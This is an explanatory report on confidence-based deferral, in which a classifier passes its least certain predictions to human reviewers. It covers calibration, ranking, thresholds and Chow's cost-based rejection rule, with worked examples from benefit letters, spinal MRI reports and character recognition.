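# Confidence-based deferral: passing a classifier's least certain predictions to people

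## What it means to pass a prediction to a person

A probabilistic classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes and attaches a probability to each answer. In confidence-based deferral, the program classifies the cases where its probability is close to 0 or 1, and a person classifies those where it is near the middle. Researchers have tried this on medical reports, factory images and online comments, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used it to code reports of workplace injuries. Much of the literature uses older names for it, mainly "classification with a reject option" and "selective classification".

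For example, suppose an office receives letters every day, a few of them urgent, and a model marks each one urgent or not urgent. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, uses a similar system. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from November 2025, a language model reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and lists people who may need urgent help. Staff then check the list.

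### From a probability to a decision

For each letter, the model outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the letter belongs to the positive class. The positive class is the one the office is looking for, here the urgent letters. The office turns p into an answer using a decision boundary, the probability at which the predicted class changes. The boundary is usually 0.5, though an office has reason to move it if one kind of error does it more harm than the other. With a boundary of 0.5, letters at 0.51 and 0.97 are both marked urgent, but deferral depends on the difference between them, which the mark doesn't show.

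The model makes a false positive (a false alarm) when it marks an ordinary letter urgent, and a false negative (a miss) when it marks an urgent letter not urgent.

The two can be very unequal in number. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a record from October 2025, describes a second tool, which checks around 2 million online messages a month from benefit claimants. It searches for words and phrases, weights them, converts the result into a probability of urgency and flags the message if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In 2024 only 15.3% of the flagged messages were urgent, and the rest were false alarms. DWP expects many false alarms when urgent messages are so rare. The tool flagged 79.7% of the urgent messages and missed the rest. The figure for misses is less certain, because the staff who labelled the data had flagged only messages containing certain key words, and an urgent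 message without those words may count in the data as non-urgent.

DWP's case managers still read every message. The flag changes the order in which they read them, so the system prioritises messages rather than deferring them. It would be deferral if nobody read the messages the classifier was confident about.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. *Probability calibration*, a manual page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the standard example of a calibrated model, in which about 80% of the cases with a predicted probability near 0.8 turn out positive. If an office finds that only 60 of 100 letters with a 0.8 predicted probability of being urgent were urgent, the model's probability for those letters was too high.

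Ranking is a separate property. A model ranks its errors well if its wrong predictions are closer to the decision boundary than its correct ones, whatever the exact numbers are. Suppose two models are given the same 300 letters and both mark all of them urgent.

| Letters | Actually urgent | p from model A | p from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

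Model A is calibrated and model B is badly overconfident, but they rank the letters in the same order of confidence. If the office passes the 100 least certain letters to a person, it passes the same 100 under either model, and the same 25 errors remain among the other 200. If it instead passes on every letter with confidence below 0.85, a person gets 200 letters under model A but none under model B, where all 65 errors remain.

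Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state that if a correction to a confidence score preserves the order of the cases, the model keeps the same cases at any given coverage. *COVER* (2026), a study of automatic sleep staging, draws the same conclusion. Rabanser and Papernot also tested this on a standard set of images with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling, a common correction, brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance because it reorders the cases.

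A similar near tie appears in medical text. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, derived two probabilities from one language model as it processed spinal scan reports. The average calibration error was 0.01 for the first and 0.14 for the second, but they scored 0.9974 and 0.9970 on a measure of how well accuracy holds up as the least certain cases are removed, where 1 is perfect. The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 95% of the labels in that data were negative, which makes high scores fairly easy to get.

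With two classes, the result applies to a correction to the confidence, meaning the distance of p from 0.5. A correction to p itself can change which predictions go to a person, even if it keeps the probabilities in the same order. Suppose one letter has a p of 0.30 and another has 0.75. The first is closer to 0.5, so it goes to a person first. If the correction lowers them to 0.20 and 0.60, the second letter is closer and goes first instead.

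Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. In an office where 30% of letters are urgent, a model that gives every letter 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which letters to pass on. Calibration does allow a threshold to be read as an actual probability. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, point out that a miscalibrated estimate can send the wrong number of cases to review even when its ranking is accurate, as happened with model B.

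### Two accuracies

Deferral means passing a case to a person, who decides it instead of the model. The deferral rate is the share of all cases passed to people, and coverage is the share the model keeps and decides alone. The error among kept cases, which the literature calls selective risk, is the share of those cases that the model gets wrong.

Suppose the office receives 100 letters and the model alone would get 88 right. The office defers the 20 letters nearest the boundary, which contain 8 of the 12 errors. The model now decides 80 letters with 4 errors, so its accuracy on the kept letters is 95%. The overall accuracy also depends on the person. If the person gets 16 of the 20 right, 92 of the 100 letters are correct. If the person gets all 20 right, the total is 96. If the person gets only 10 right, the total is 86, which is worse than the model alone, even though accuracy on the kept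 letters is still 95%.

The break-even point in this example is 12 out of 20, the model's score on the deferred letters. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model is. This condition is easier to meet when only the model's worst cases are deferred, and gets harder as the deferral rate rises and easier cases are included.

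*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, evaluated a model that made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The study ranked the images by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible classes, and counted the errors that remained at several levels of coverage. The last column below adds the assumption, which is not in the study, that reviewers are right 80% of the time on whatever images they receive.

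| Coverage | Errors among kept images | Error among kept cases | Total errors, with reviewers 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% | 708 |
| 90% | 281 | 3.12% | 481 |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% | 498 |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% | 643 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% | 1,008 |

The error among kept cases falls steadily down the table. The total error falls at first and then rises, and at 50% coverage the model and reviewers together make more mistakes than the model would have made alone. At that point the reviewers are handling 5,000 images, and the model was already right on 86% of them. An organisation that reported only the third column would see steady improvement.

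It therefore matters which of the two accuracies a study measures. Work on selective classification usually measures accuracy only on the cases the model keeps. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), for instance, measures the error among accepted predictions and sets rejected ones aside as lower-confidence candidates that an expert might handle. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) defines a deferring system as the combination of the model, the human expert and the rule that chooses which of them decides. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also scores the combined result, but it assumes moderators are always right, so its scores are an upper limit on what real moderators could achieve.

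A fixed figure for reviewers' accuracy, such as 80%, is a simplification. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. The deferral rule affects the mix of classes reviewers receive, so changing the rule may also change their accuracy.

### Holding the threshold or the rate

An office that wants to defer its least certain letters has to decide where to set the cutoff. It can measure certainty by relative confidence, which is twice the distance of p from 0.5, so it ranges from 0 at the boundary to 1 at either end. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, use an equivalent scale and note that the model therefore keeps a confident negative on the same terms as a confident positive.

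One option is to fix a confidence threshold, θ, and defer every letter whose confidence falls below it. With θ at 0.6, a person decides every letter whose p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. On an ordinary day that might be 100 letters out of 1,000. If a change in the benefit rules then brings in unfamiliar kinds of letters, the number in that range might rise to 250. The standard for automatic decisions stays the same, but the reviewers have two and a half times as much work.

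The other option is to fix the deferral rate, say at 10%. The reviewers then get 100 letters on both days. On the second day, those 100 are only the least certain letters in the band, and the model decides 150 letters that would have gone to a person under a fixed threshold. The office has accepted more uncertainty without anyone choosing to. A fixed rate also doesn't fully fix the workload, since 10% of a heavier post is more letters. An office with two reviewers and no overtime can review only a fixed number of letters a day, however many arrive.

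In practice the two controls are easy to confuse. Palomba and colleagues describe a common way to reach a target coverage, which is to score a set of past cases and place the threshold at the matching percentile. An office that does this only once has a fixed threshold, and its deferral rate will drift as the incoming letters change. To hold the rate steady, it must either wait for each new batch of letters and rank it, or keep adjusting the threshold as letters arrive.

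Some scores are also too coarse for either control to work smoothly. Sun and colleagues studied language models that report their confidence as a number, across 25 combinations of model and dataset. The median combination produced only six distinct levels of confidence, and the most common level typically covered 58% of the cases. An operator who wants to keep the most confident 70% may find that no threshold keeps that share, because all the cases at one level are kept or deferred together. Asking the models for more decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations where the study tried it.

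An organisation may care less about either control than about the resulting errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, formalise two such aims. The first is to maximise coverage while capping the error among kept cases, and the second is to minimise that error while guaranteeing a given coverage. They prove that both aims lead to the same kind of rule as setting a penalty for each deferral. The rule ranks cases by expected error and defers those above a cutoff, and only the cutoff depends on the aim.

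The proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but an office has only past data. Jürgens and colleagues warn that a threshold tuned to hit a target error on past cases can miss it on new ones. Methods with a statistical guarantee leave a margin for this, so the classifier keeps fewer cases. With error capped at 5%, *ShiftGuard*'s procedure kept 8,482 images with an error of 2.05%. Keeping 9,000 would have raised the error to 3.12%, still under the cap, so the guarantee sent more than 500 extra images to review.

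### The eight cases

The rest of this report examines eight cases, each chosen because it shows one part of the method especially clearly. The spinal scan reports of Strong and colleagues show the ordering rule, and C. K. Chow's work on character recognition, which began in the 1950s, ties the threshold to how much harm an error does. In the factory inspection system of *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a threshold that looked merely cautious sent 237 of 270 images to people. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by the economist Alexander Measure, describes a threshold for US injury reports chosen for the combined quality of machine and human codes. The online comments case adds a limit on reviewers' time. In the river temperature warnings of Yu and colleagues, a missed warning does far more harm than a false alarm. The breast screening case goes beyond the model's confidence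 to a method that learns when to trust a model over a clinician, as summarized in *Answer or Defer?* (2026). The eighth case combines European law on human review with evidence on what reviewers do with the cases they receive.

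## Spinal scan reports in Oxford: ordering cases by distance from 0.5

Radiologists write up their findings from lower-back MRI scans in free text. Strong and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a system that uses a language model to turn this text into yes-or-no answers and passes the least certain ones to a person. They published it in April 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The system ranks answers only by how far their scores are from 0.5, and defers the closest.

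The system looks for stenosis, a narrowing that can press on nerves, in the central spinal canal, the lateral recess at the canal's side, and the foramen, the opening through which a nerve leaves the spine. The model answers one yes-or-no question for each of these three areas at each of six levels of the spine, so each report produces 18 questions. The dataset's 100 reports produce 1,800 questions, and the correct answer is no for about 95% of them. The researchers used 70% of the data to build and adjust the system and tested it on the other 540 questions. At that rate, the correct answer is yes for about 27 of the test questions, so small differences between methods depend on a few cases.

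### Three probabilities from one model

The system can get p, the probability that the narrowing is present, in three ways.

The simplest way to get a probability from the model is to ask for one. The prompt tells the model to give the best reason for the disorder and the best reason against it, then a conclusion and a percentage. In one example, the report describes a narrowed foramen that compresses a nerve but never uses the term "foraminal stenosis", and the model gives 60%. *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, prints the whole prompt. The prompt forbids an answer of exactly 50% and tells the model that if a report doesn't mention a disorder, it should take this as a sign that the disorder is absent.

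The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict the disorder from the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it produces each piece of text. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over the whole answer, which gave the network 5,120 numbers as input. This method needs access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't give.

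The third probability is the mean of the other two, so it falls on the same side of 0.5 as whichever of them is further from 0.5. If the stated probability is 0.60 and the hidden-state probability is 0.10, the mean is 0.35, so the prediction is no.

The language model was the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu V2, an open model. The researchers tuned it on answers written by the 70-billion-parameter version, after filtering out most of the answers that disagreed with the correct label. The tuned model needed about 6 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital could run it on its own computer and keep patients' data in the building.

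### The sorting rule, step by step

The rule takes a batch of probabilities and does four things:

1. For each case, compute the relative confidence, 2|p − 0.5|.
2. Sort the cases from the lowest relative confidence to the highest.
3. Defer cases from the top of the list.
4. Stop at the first case whose relative confidence is θ or more.

The table sorts ten example cases by the distance of their probability, p, from 0.5. The probabilities are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.88 and 0.97. The last column is the chance that the model's answer is wrong if p is calibrated, which is p when the model answers no and 1 − p when it answers yes.

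| Place in the queue | p | Model's answer | Relative confidence | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | no | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | yes | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.35 | no | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.15 | no | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.88 | yes | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.10 | no | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.07 | no | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.04 | no | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.97 | yes | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.02 | no | 0.96 | 0.02 |

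The last column adds up to 1.73, the number of errors to expect if the model decides all ten cases. The first three cases account for 1.20 of those errors. Deferring these three, 30% of the cases, removes 69% of the model's expected errors and lowers the expected error rate among the cases it keeps from 17.3% to 7.6%. Deferring a fourth case would remove only another 0.15 expected errors.

Any θ above 0.30 and up to 0.70 defers exactly these three cases, because no case has a relative confidence between those values. Raising θ from 0.35 to 0.65 would therefore make the system no more cautious. A θ of 0.75 would add one case, and 0.85 would add three. It helps to look at where the model's probabilities lie before choosing θ. Strong and colleagues leave the choice to "operational constraints and/or risk appetite", while C. K. Chow, whose work is covered in the next section, derives it from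 the penalty assigned to an error.

### Other measures of uncertainty give the same queue

Papers on deferral use several measures of uncertainty, but with two classes they all rank cases in the same order. If c is the relative confidence, the probability of the more likely class is (1 + c)/2, and the product p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, is (1 − c²)/4. Entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. The order is the same because all three depend on p only through c, and as c grows the first rises while the other two fall.

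| p | Relative confidence | Top-class probability | p(1 − p) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2475 | 0.993 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.971 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.934 |

The measures give different numbers, so a threshold for one has to be converted before it works for another. For example, a θ of 0.6 corresponds to a top-class probability of 0.8.

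With three or more classes, the measures can rank cases differently. Suppose a model gives one case probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first case is less certain by top-class probability, but the second is less certain by entropy because its remaining probability is spread over two classes.

### Why the rule treats yes and no alike

The classifier answers no when p is 0.1 and yes when p is 0.9. If p is calibrated, each answer is wrong 10% of the time, so the rule gives both cases the same priority. Swapping which class is called positive doesn't change the order, because it turns every p into 1 − p and leaves every distance from 0.5 the same.

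Sorting by p alone would instead put the most likely positives first, as DWP's message tool does. Reviewers would then start with the case at 0.97, where they would almost never change the answer.

Despite this symmetry, people may receive more cases from one predicted class than the other. In the worked example, they get two of the seven predicted negatives and one of the three predicted positives, and the split depends entirely on where the probabilities fall. Errors on the two sides may also do unequal harm. Here, a missed narrowing and a false alarm each count as one error, and the river temperature case covers what to do when one is much worse than the other.

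The symmetry also depends on p being equally well calibrated on both sides of 0.5. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a language model for which this doesn't hold. The model forecasts events and states the probability that its forecast is right. These probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 but far too high above it, and forecasts with a stated probability of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. If someone used these probabilities to label forecasts as right or wrong, ordering by distance from 0.5 would give 0.25 and 0.75 the same place in the queue, even though the label would be wrong about a quarter of the time at 0.25 and 56% of the time at 0.75.

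One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of prediction, as in *RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for radiology reports. Its model needed only modest thresholds to label definitely absent findings, but stricter ones for definitely present findings. No threshold reached the target quality for findings the radiologist had called uncertain, so every report with such a label went to a person. Under the strictest settings, the system handled 140 of 255 reports alone.

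### What recalibration does to the queue

The previous section showed that a correction to p can change which cases are deferred even if it keeps the probabilities in the same order. The log-odds of a case, ln(p/(1 − p)), make it easy to see which corrections do this. They are 0 when p is 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, and relative confidence depends only on their absolute value.

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by the same positive number, so the case nearest to 0 stays nearest and the order of the queue doesn't change. In the worked example, dividing by 2 moves the 0.97 to 0.85 and the 0.60 to 0.55. With θ at 0.5, though, the system would now defer five cases instead of three.

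Adding a constant to the log-odds is different because it moves every case in the same direction, some towards the boundary and some away from it. This is the standard correction when positives are rarer in use than in training. If half the training cases were positive but only a quarter of the new ones are, the right correction divides the odds by 3, which subtracts about 1.1 from the log-odds. In the worked example, 0.60 becomes 0.33, 0.88 becomes 0.71, 0.45 becomes 0.21 and 0.35 becomes 0.15. The first three cases in the queue are now those that started at 0.60, 0.88 and 0.45, so the confident yes at 0.88 has replaced the case at 0.35.

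### The accuracy-rejection curve

To compare sources of probability, Strong and colleagues defer cases one at a time from the top of the queue and record the model's accuracy on the remaining cases. This produces an accuracy-rejection curve, which starts at the model's accuracy on all cases and by convention ends at 100%, when every case has been deferred. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) proposed the curve for choosing between classifiers of gene-expression data in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*.

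Nadeem and colleagues found that the best classifier without deferral is often not the best with it. In one experiment on synthetic data, a support vector machine was right about 87% of the time and a random forest 85% when no cases were deferred, but the random forest was more accurate when half were.

The area under the curve reduces it to a single number. Areas of this kind depend only on how the confidence orders the cases (*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, 2026). The area also weights every deferral rate equally, so half the weight goes to rates above 50%, which are of little interest to a hospital that can review 5% of cases.

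Strong and colleagues add a test of good deferral, that accuracy should show a "strictly monotonic" rise as more cases are deferred. No real system can pass this test if it is taken literally, because every deferred case would have to be an error. If the model has made k errors on the n cases it keeps, deferring a case it got right raises its error rate from k/n to k/(n − 1). Suppose that in the worked example the model was wrong on the cases at 0.60 and 0.15 and right on the other eight. Its accuracy starts at 80%. Deferring the first case, a correct one, lowers it to 77.8%. The next three deferrals take it to 87.5%, 85.7% and 100%, after which it can't rise any further.

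The claim does hold on average. If p is calibrated, removing the case with the highest chance of error lowers the mean chance of error among the rest, unless all the cases have the same chance of error. Nadeem and colleagues trace this result to Chow, and warn that his optimal trade-off between error and rejection requires exact knowledge of the probabilities, which real classifiers only estimate. A small dip in a measured curve therefore doesn't indicate a bad ordering, but a dip that lasts for dozens of cases does, because the model was more accurate on the cases it deferred than on the ones it kept.

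### What the Oxford tests found

The table gives the area under the curve for each model and each source of probability.

| Model | Stated in the text | Hidden states | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before tuning | 0.8975 | 0.9947 | 0.9933 |
| Large, no tuning | 0.9735 | 0.9972 | 0.9973 |
| Small, after tuning | 0.9875 | 0.9974 | 0.9970 |

A program that answered no to every question and deferred at random would score about 0.95 on this data, and the untuned small model's stated probabilities scored lower than that. Tuning improved them a great deal. Even so, the tuned model's hidden states ordered its errors better than its stated probabilities did, and the area above the curve was almost five times as large for the stated probabilities.

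The mean nearly tied with hidden states at ordering cases and was slightly better at classifying them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct, was 0.94, against 0.93 for hidden states and 0.88 for stated probabilities. The researchers therefore tried ordering the cases by hidden states and classifying them with the mean. This did better than hidden states alone when fewer than 5% of cases were deferred, though only at a lenient level of statistical significance (p < 0.1). At higher deferral rates it made no significant difference.

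Using the hidden-state probability to decide which cases to defer, but the mean of the hidden-state and stated probabilities to decide the answer, has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the hidden-state probability is 0.05 and the stated one is 0.99. The system keeps the case because 0.05 is far from 0.5. But the mean is 0.52, so the system answers yes without human review, at a probability barely above even.

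Strong and colleagues also propose a new measure of calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ten bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. When 95% of the answers are no, nearly all the cases fall into the lowest bins, so the middle bins, where deferral happens, have little effect on the result.

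The new measure mixes the usual bin weights with equal ones. A bin holding a share s of the cases gets a weight of (1 − γ)s + γ/10, and the researchers set γ to 0.3. A bin with 90% of the cases then has a weight of 0.66, and a bin with 1% has 0.037. For the tuned model, the error of the hidden-state probabilities rises from 0.01 to 0.08 under the new measure. Much of their apparent calibration therefore came from the easy negatives. The error of the mean rises from 0.14 to 0.16, and that of the stated probabilities falls from 0.27 to 0.23.

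This correction is reasonable, but it gives every bin that contains any cases a weight of at least 0.03. In a test set this small, a middle bin may hold only a few cases, and its gap would then be mostly noise. Of the three sources, hidden states rank first and stated probabilities last for all three models, by either measure.

Language models usually overstate their confidence, but the tuned model's stated probabilities must have understated it. The model was rarely wrong on this data, so an average gap of 0.27 can only come from answers like "30%" where the disorder was almost never present.

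### The pilot with twenty people

The researchers then gave the 30 least certain test cases to 20 people, all researchers with a biomedical background, none of whom specialised in the spine. The team chose the number of cases first, then set the threshold θ to the relative confidence of the 31st case.

Each participant read a report and answered the question. If the answer matched the model's, the participant moved on. If not, the participant learned of the disagreement, saw the model's reasons for and against, its conclusion and its probability, and could then change the answer or keep it. All 20 participants were more accurate after seeing this guidance. On average they also did better than the model alone on these cases, which is necessary for deferral to raise overall accuracy. Whether participants changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply giving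 in to it.

The pilot can't show how much of the improvement came from the written reasons. It had no comparison group that was told only that the model disagreed and then given a second try, and that alone might have prompted a more careful reading. The design also gave participants no help when they and the model had made the same mistake, which is when they needed it most. Spinal specialists might have gained less, or needed no guidance.

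### How well language models rank their own errors

The Oxford models date from 2023, and several studies have since tested whether newer models' confidence scores are good enough to sort cases by. Most report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

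*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right, scoring between 0.51 and 0.70. The probability a model assigned to the letter of its answer, which some providers make available, scored between 0.71 and 0.87 and did better than stated confidence for every model.

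Newer models seem to do better. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tests six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and reports AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 for stated confidence. The questions differ from Bentegeac's, so the models may not account for all of the gain. The figure for Gemini is also hard to believe. Gemini gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, and 79% of those were right, compared with 78% of all its answers. With so many answers tied at 100, its AUROC over the pooled answers could not reach 0.6, but the paper gives 0.79.

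Ties are a problem for sorting even when the AUROC is good. In Dai and Wang's study, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Sun and colleagues found similarly coarse scores. The two-sided rule creates more ties because it gives values on opposite sides of 50%, such as 40% and 60%, the same relative confidence. If a model uses only multiples of 5 and never 50, as the Oxford prompt requires, just ten levels remain for the whole queue. When the cutoff falls inside a group of ties, the cases that go to a person have to be chosen some other way. The optimal rule that Franc and colleagues derive allows for a random choice at this point. Averaging with a hidden-state probability, as in Oxford, also breaks most ties, and uses some information rather than chance.

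Confidence scores bunch in the same way in studies of radiology text, the closest to the Oxford task. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models that rated their confidence from 1 to 5 mostly answered 5, whether or not the prompt told them to act as a radiologist. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69% of its answers, and that no model tested had a correlation between confidence and accuracy above 0.124.

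A coarse confidence scale can still be useful if the few low scores fall on the cases the model tends to get wrong. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, a model checked 886,788 items and labelled its confidence high for 91% of them, medium for the rest and low for none. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.95 on the high-confidence items and 0.31 on the medium-confidence ones. An organisation using those labels could usefully defer the 9% marked medium to people.

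Internal signals may not always be the better choice. Strong and colleagues concluded in 2024 that stated probabilities alone are inadequate for deferral. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this, citing hidden-state classifiers that scored 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance. But in the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied most closely, hidden states and stated confidence ranked errors almost equally well (0.756 and 0.758), and hidden states were better only in calibration. In two other models, hidden states also ranked errors better, though in one of them the advantage could have been due to chance once the researchers removed answers that leaked into the reasoning.

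*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of measuring uncertainty across 80 models, and again a different method worked best. A second model read each answer and scored how much it hedged, with words like "probably" or "might". These scores generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers or token probabilities did. For the smallest models, this advantage was partly accidental, because the second model also gave high uncertainty scores to answers that ignored the instructions, and those were often wrong.

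Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the choice of measurement can decide whether stated or token confidence looks better, even for identical answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence also varies with the format requested, such as a number from 0 to 100 or one of five labels. An organisation that changes its prompt should therefore expect a different queue and must choose θ again.

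The best result among these studies comes from agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 80.5% of the tasks in the AppWorld benchmark. Setting aside the 10% with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the remaining tasks to 89.2%. A perfect ordering would have reached 89.4%, so the model had failed almost every task set aside.

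## Character recognition: how the cost of an error sets the threshold

Strong and colleagues left the choice of θ to each organisation, but C. K. Chow had worked out decades earlier how to derive it from costs. Chow worked on the automatic reading of printed characters at Burroughs, an American maker of business machines. Worn print and electrical noise make some characters hard to read. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats the reading of each character as a choice between actions with different costs. One action is to name no character, which Chow called rejection. Rejection is the same as deferral when a person then reads the character.

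Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, credit Chow's paper with solving two versions of the problem. In one, each deferral carries a penalty, and in the other, deferrals carry no penalty up to a fixed share of all characters. In a second paper, from 1970, Chow describes how errors fall as deferrals rise.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a correct reading costs 0, an error costs E and a deferral costs D, where D is smaller than E. If the machine's best guess has a chance e of being wrong, naming the character costs e × E on average. Deferring always costs D, so it costs less than naming the character when e is greater than D/E. Under Chow's rule, the machine defers every character whose chance of error exceeds this ratio, written t.

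Only the ratio matters, so an office can set t without pricing an error in money. It decides how many characters it would have a person read to avoid one error, and t is 1 divided by that number.

If a machine only has to tell 3s from 8s, and p is the probability of an 8, its chance of error e is p when it answers 3 and 1 − p when it answers 8. It therefore defers when p lies between t and 1 − t. Relative confidence equals 1 − 2e, so e exceeds t exactly when relative confidence is below θ = 1 − 2t.

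| Cost of an error, in hand readings | t | Band of p that goes to a person | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.98 |

The table also shows the error cost that a chosen threshold implies. An organisation that sets θ at 0.98 because it sounds careful is acting as if one error cost as much as 100 hand readings, whether or not anyone there believes that.

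The first row gives the limit for two classes. Combes and Ferrie (2015) point out in *Cost of postselection in decision theory* that a deferral is never worth making if it costs more than half as much as an error, because a coin toss is right half the time. With ten digits the limit rises to 90% of the cost of an error, because a random guess is wrong 90% of the time.

With t at 0.2, the rule depends only on whether p is below 0.2, above 0.8 or in between. The machine answers 8 whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) use this in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* to avoid estimating p. They train one classifier to tell whether p is above 0.2 and another to tell whether it is above 0.8, and defer the cases on which the two disagree.

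Suppose an error costs as much as ten hand readings, so t is 0.1 and θ is 0.8. The ten cases that illustrated the sorting rule in the Oxford section can stand for ten characters. The table gives the total cost as the classifier defers more of them, starting with the least certain.

| Characters deferred | Expected errors among the rest | Total cost, in hand readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 17.3 |
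| 3 | 0.53 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The cost is lowest at five or six deferrals. These tie because the sixth character has exactly a 0.1 chance of error, so having a person read it costs 1 and lowers the expected cost of errors by 1. With θ set to 0.8, the classifier keeps this character.

### Why no other rule makes fewer errors

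For any given deferral rate, Chow's rule minimizes the expected number of errors because it defers the characters with the highest chance of error. Suppose another rule defers the same number of characters but keeps one with a 0.3 chance of error and defers one with a 0.1 chance. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2 without changing the deferral rate. The same swap improves any rule that keeps a riskier character while deferring a safer one.

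Shekhar and colleagues prove the two-class version, in which every case the machine keeps lies at least as far from 0.5 as every case it defers. They also note that Chow's two problems differ in how the threshold is found. If a deferral has a set price, the threshold follows directly from it. An office that fixes the deferral rate instead has to find the threshold from data, but the data can be unlabeled, because the office only has to count how many characters fall within each distance of 0.5.

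The swap argument also works with more than two classes, where measures of uncertainty can disagree. It implies that cases should go to a person in order of top-class probability, lowest first, rather than by entropy. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) gives the general result that if all errors cost the same, the best score to defer on is the probability of error.

### The trade-off between errors and deferrals

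If an office lowers t slightly from 0.10, each newly deferred character has about a 0.10 chance of error, so a hundred more deferrals avoid about ten errors. This means t is the number of errors avoided per extra deferral, which is the steepness of the curve on a graph of the error rate against the deferral rate. The curve is steep at first and then flattens because the characters most likely to be misread are deferred first.

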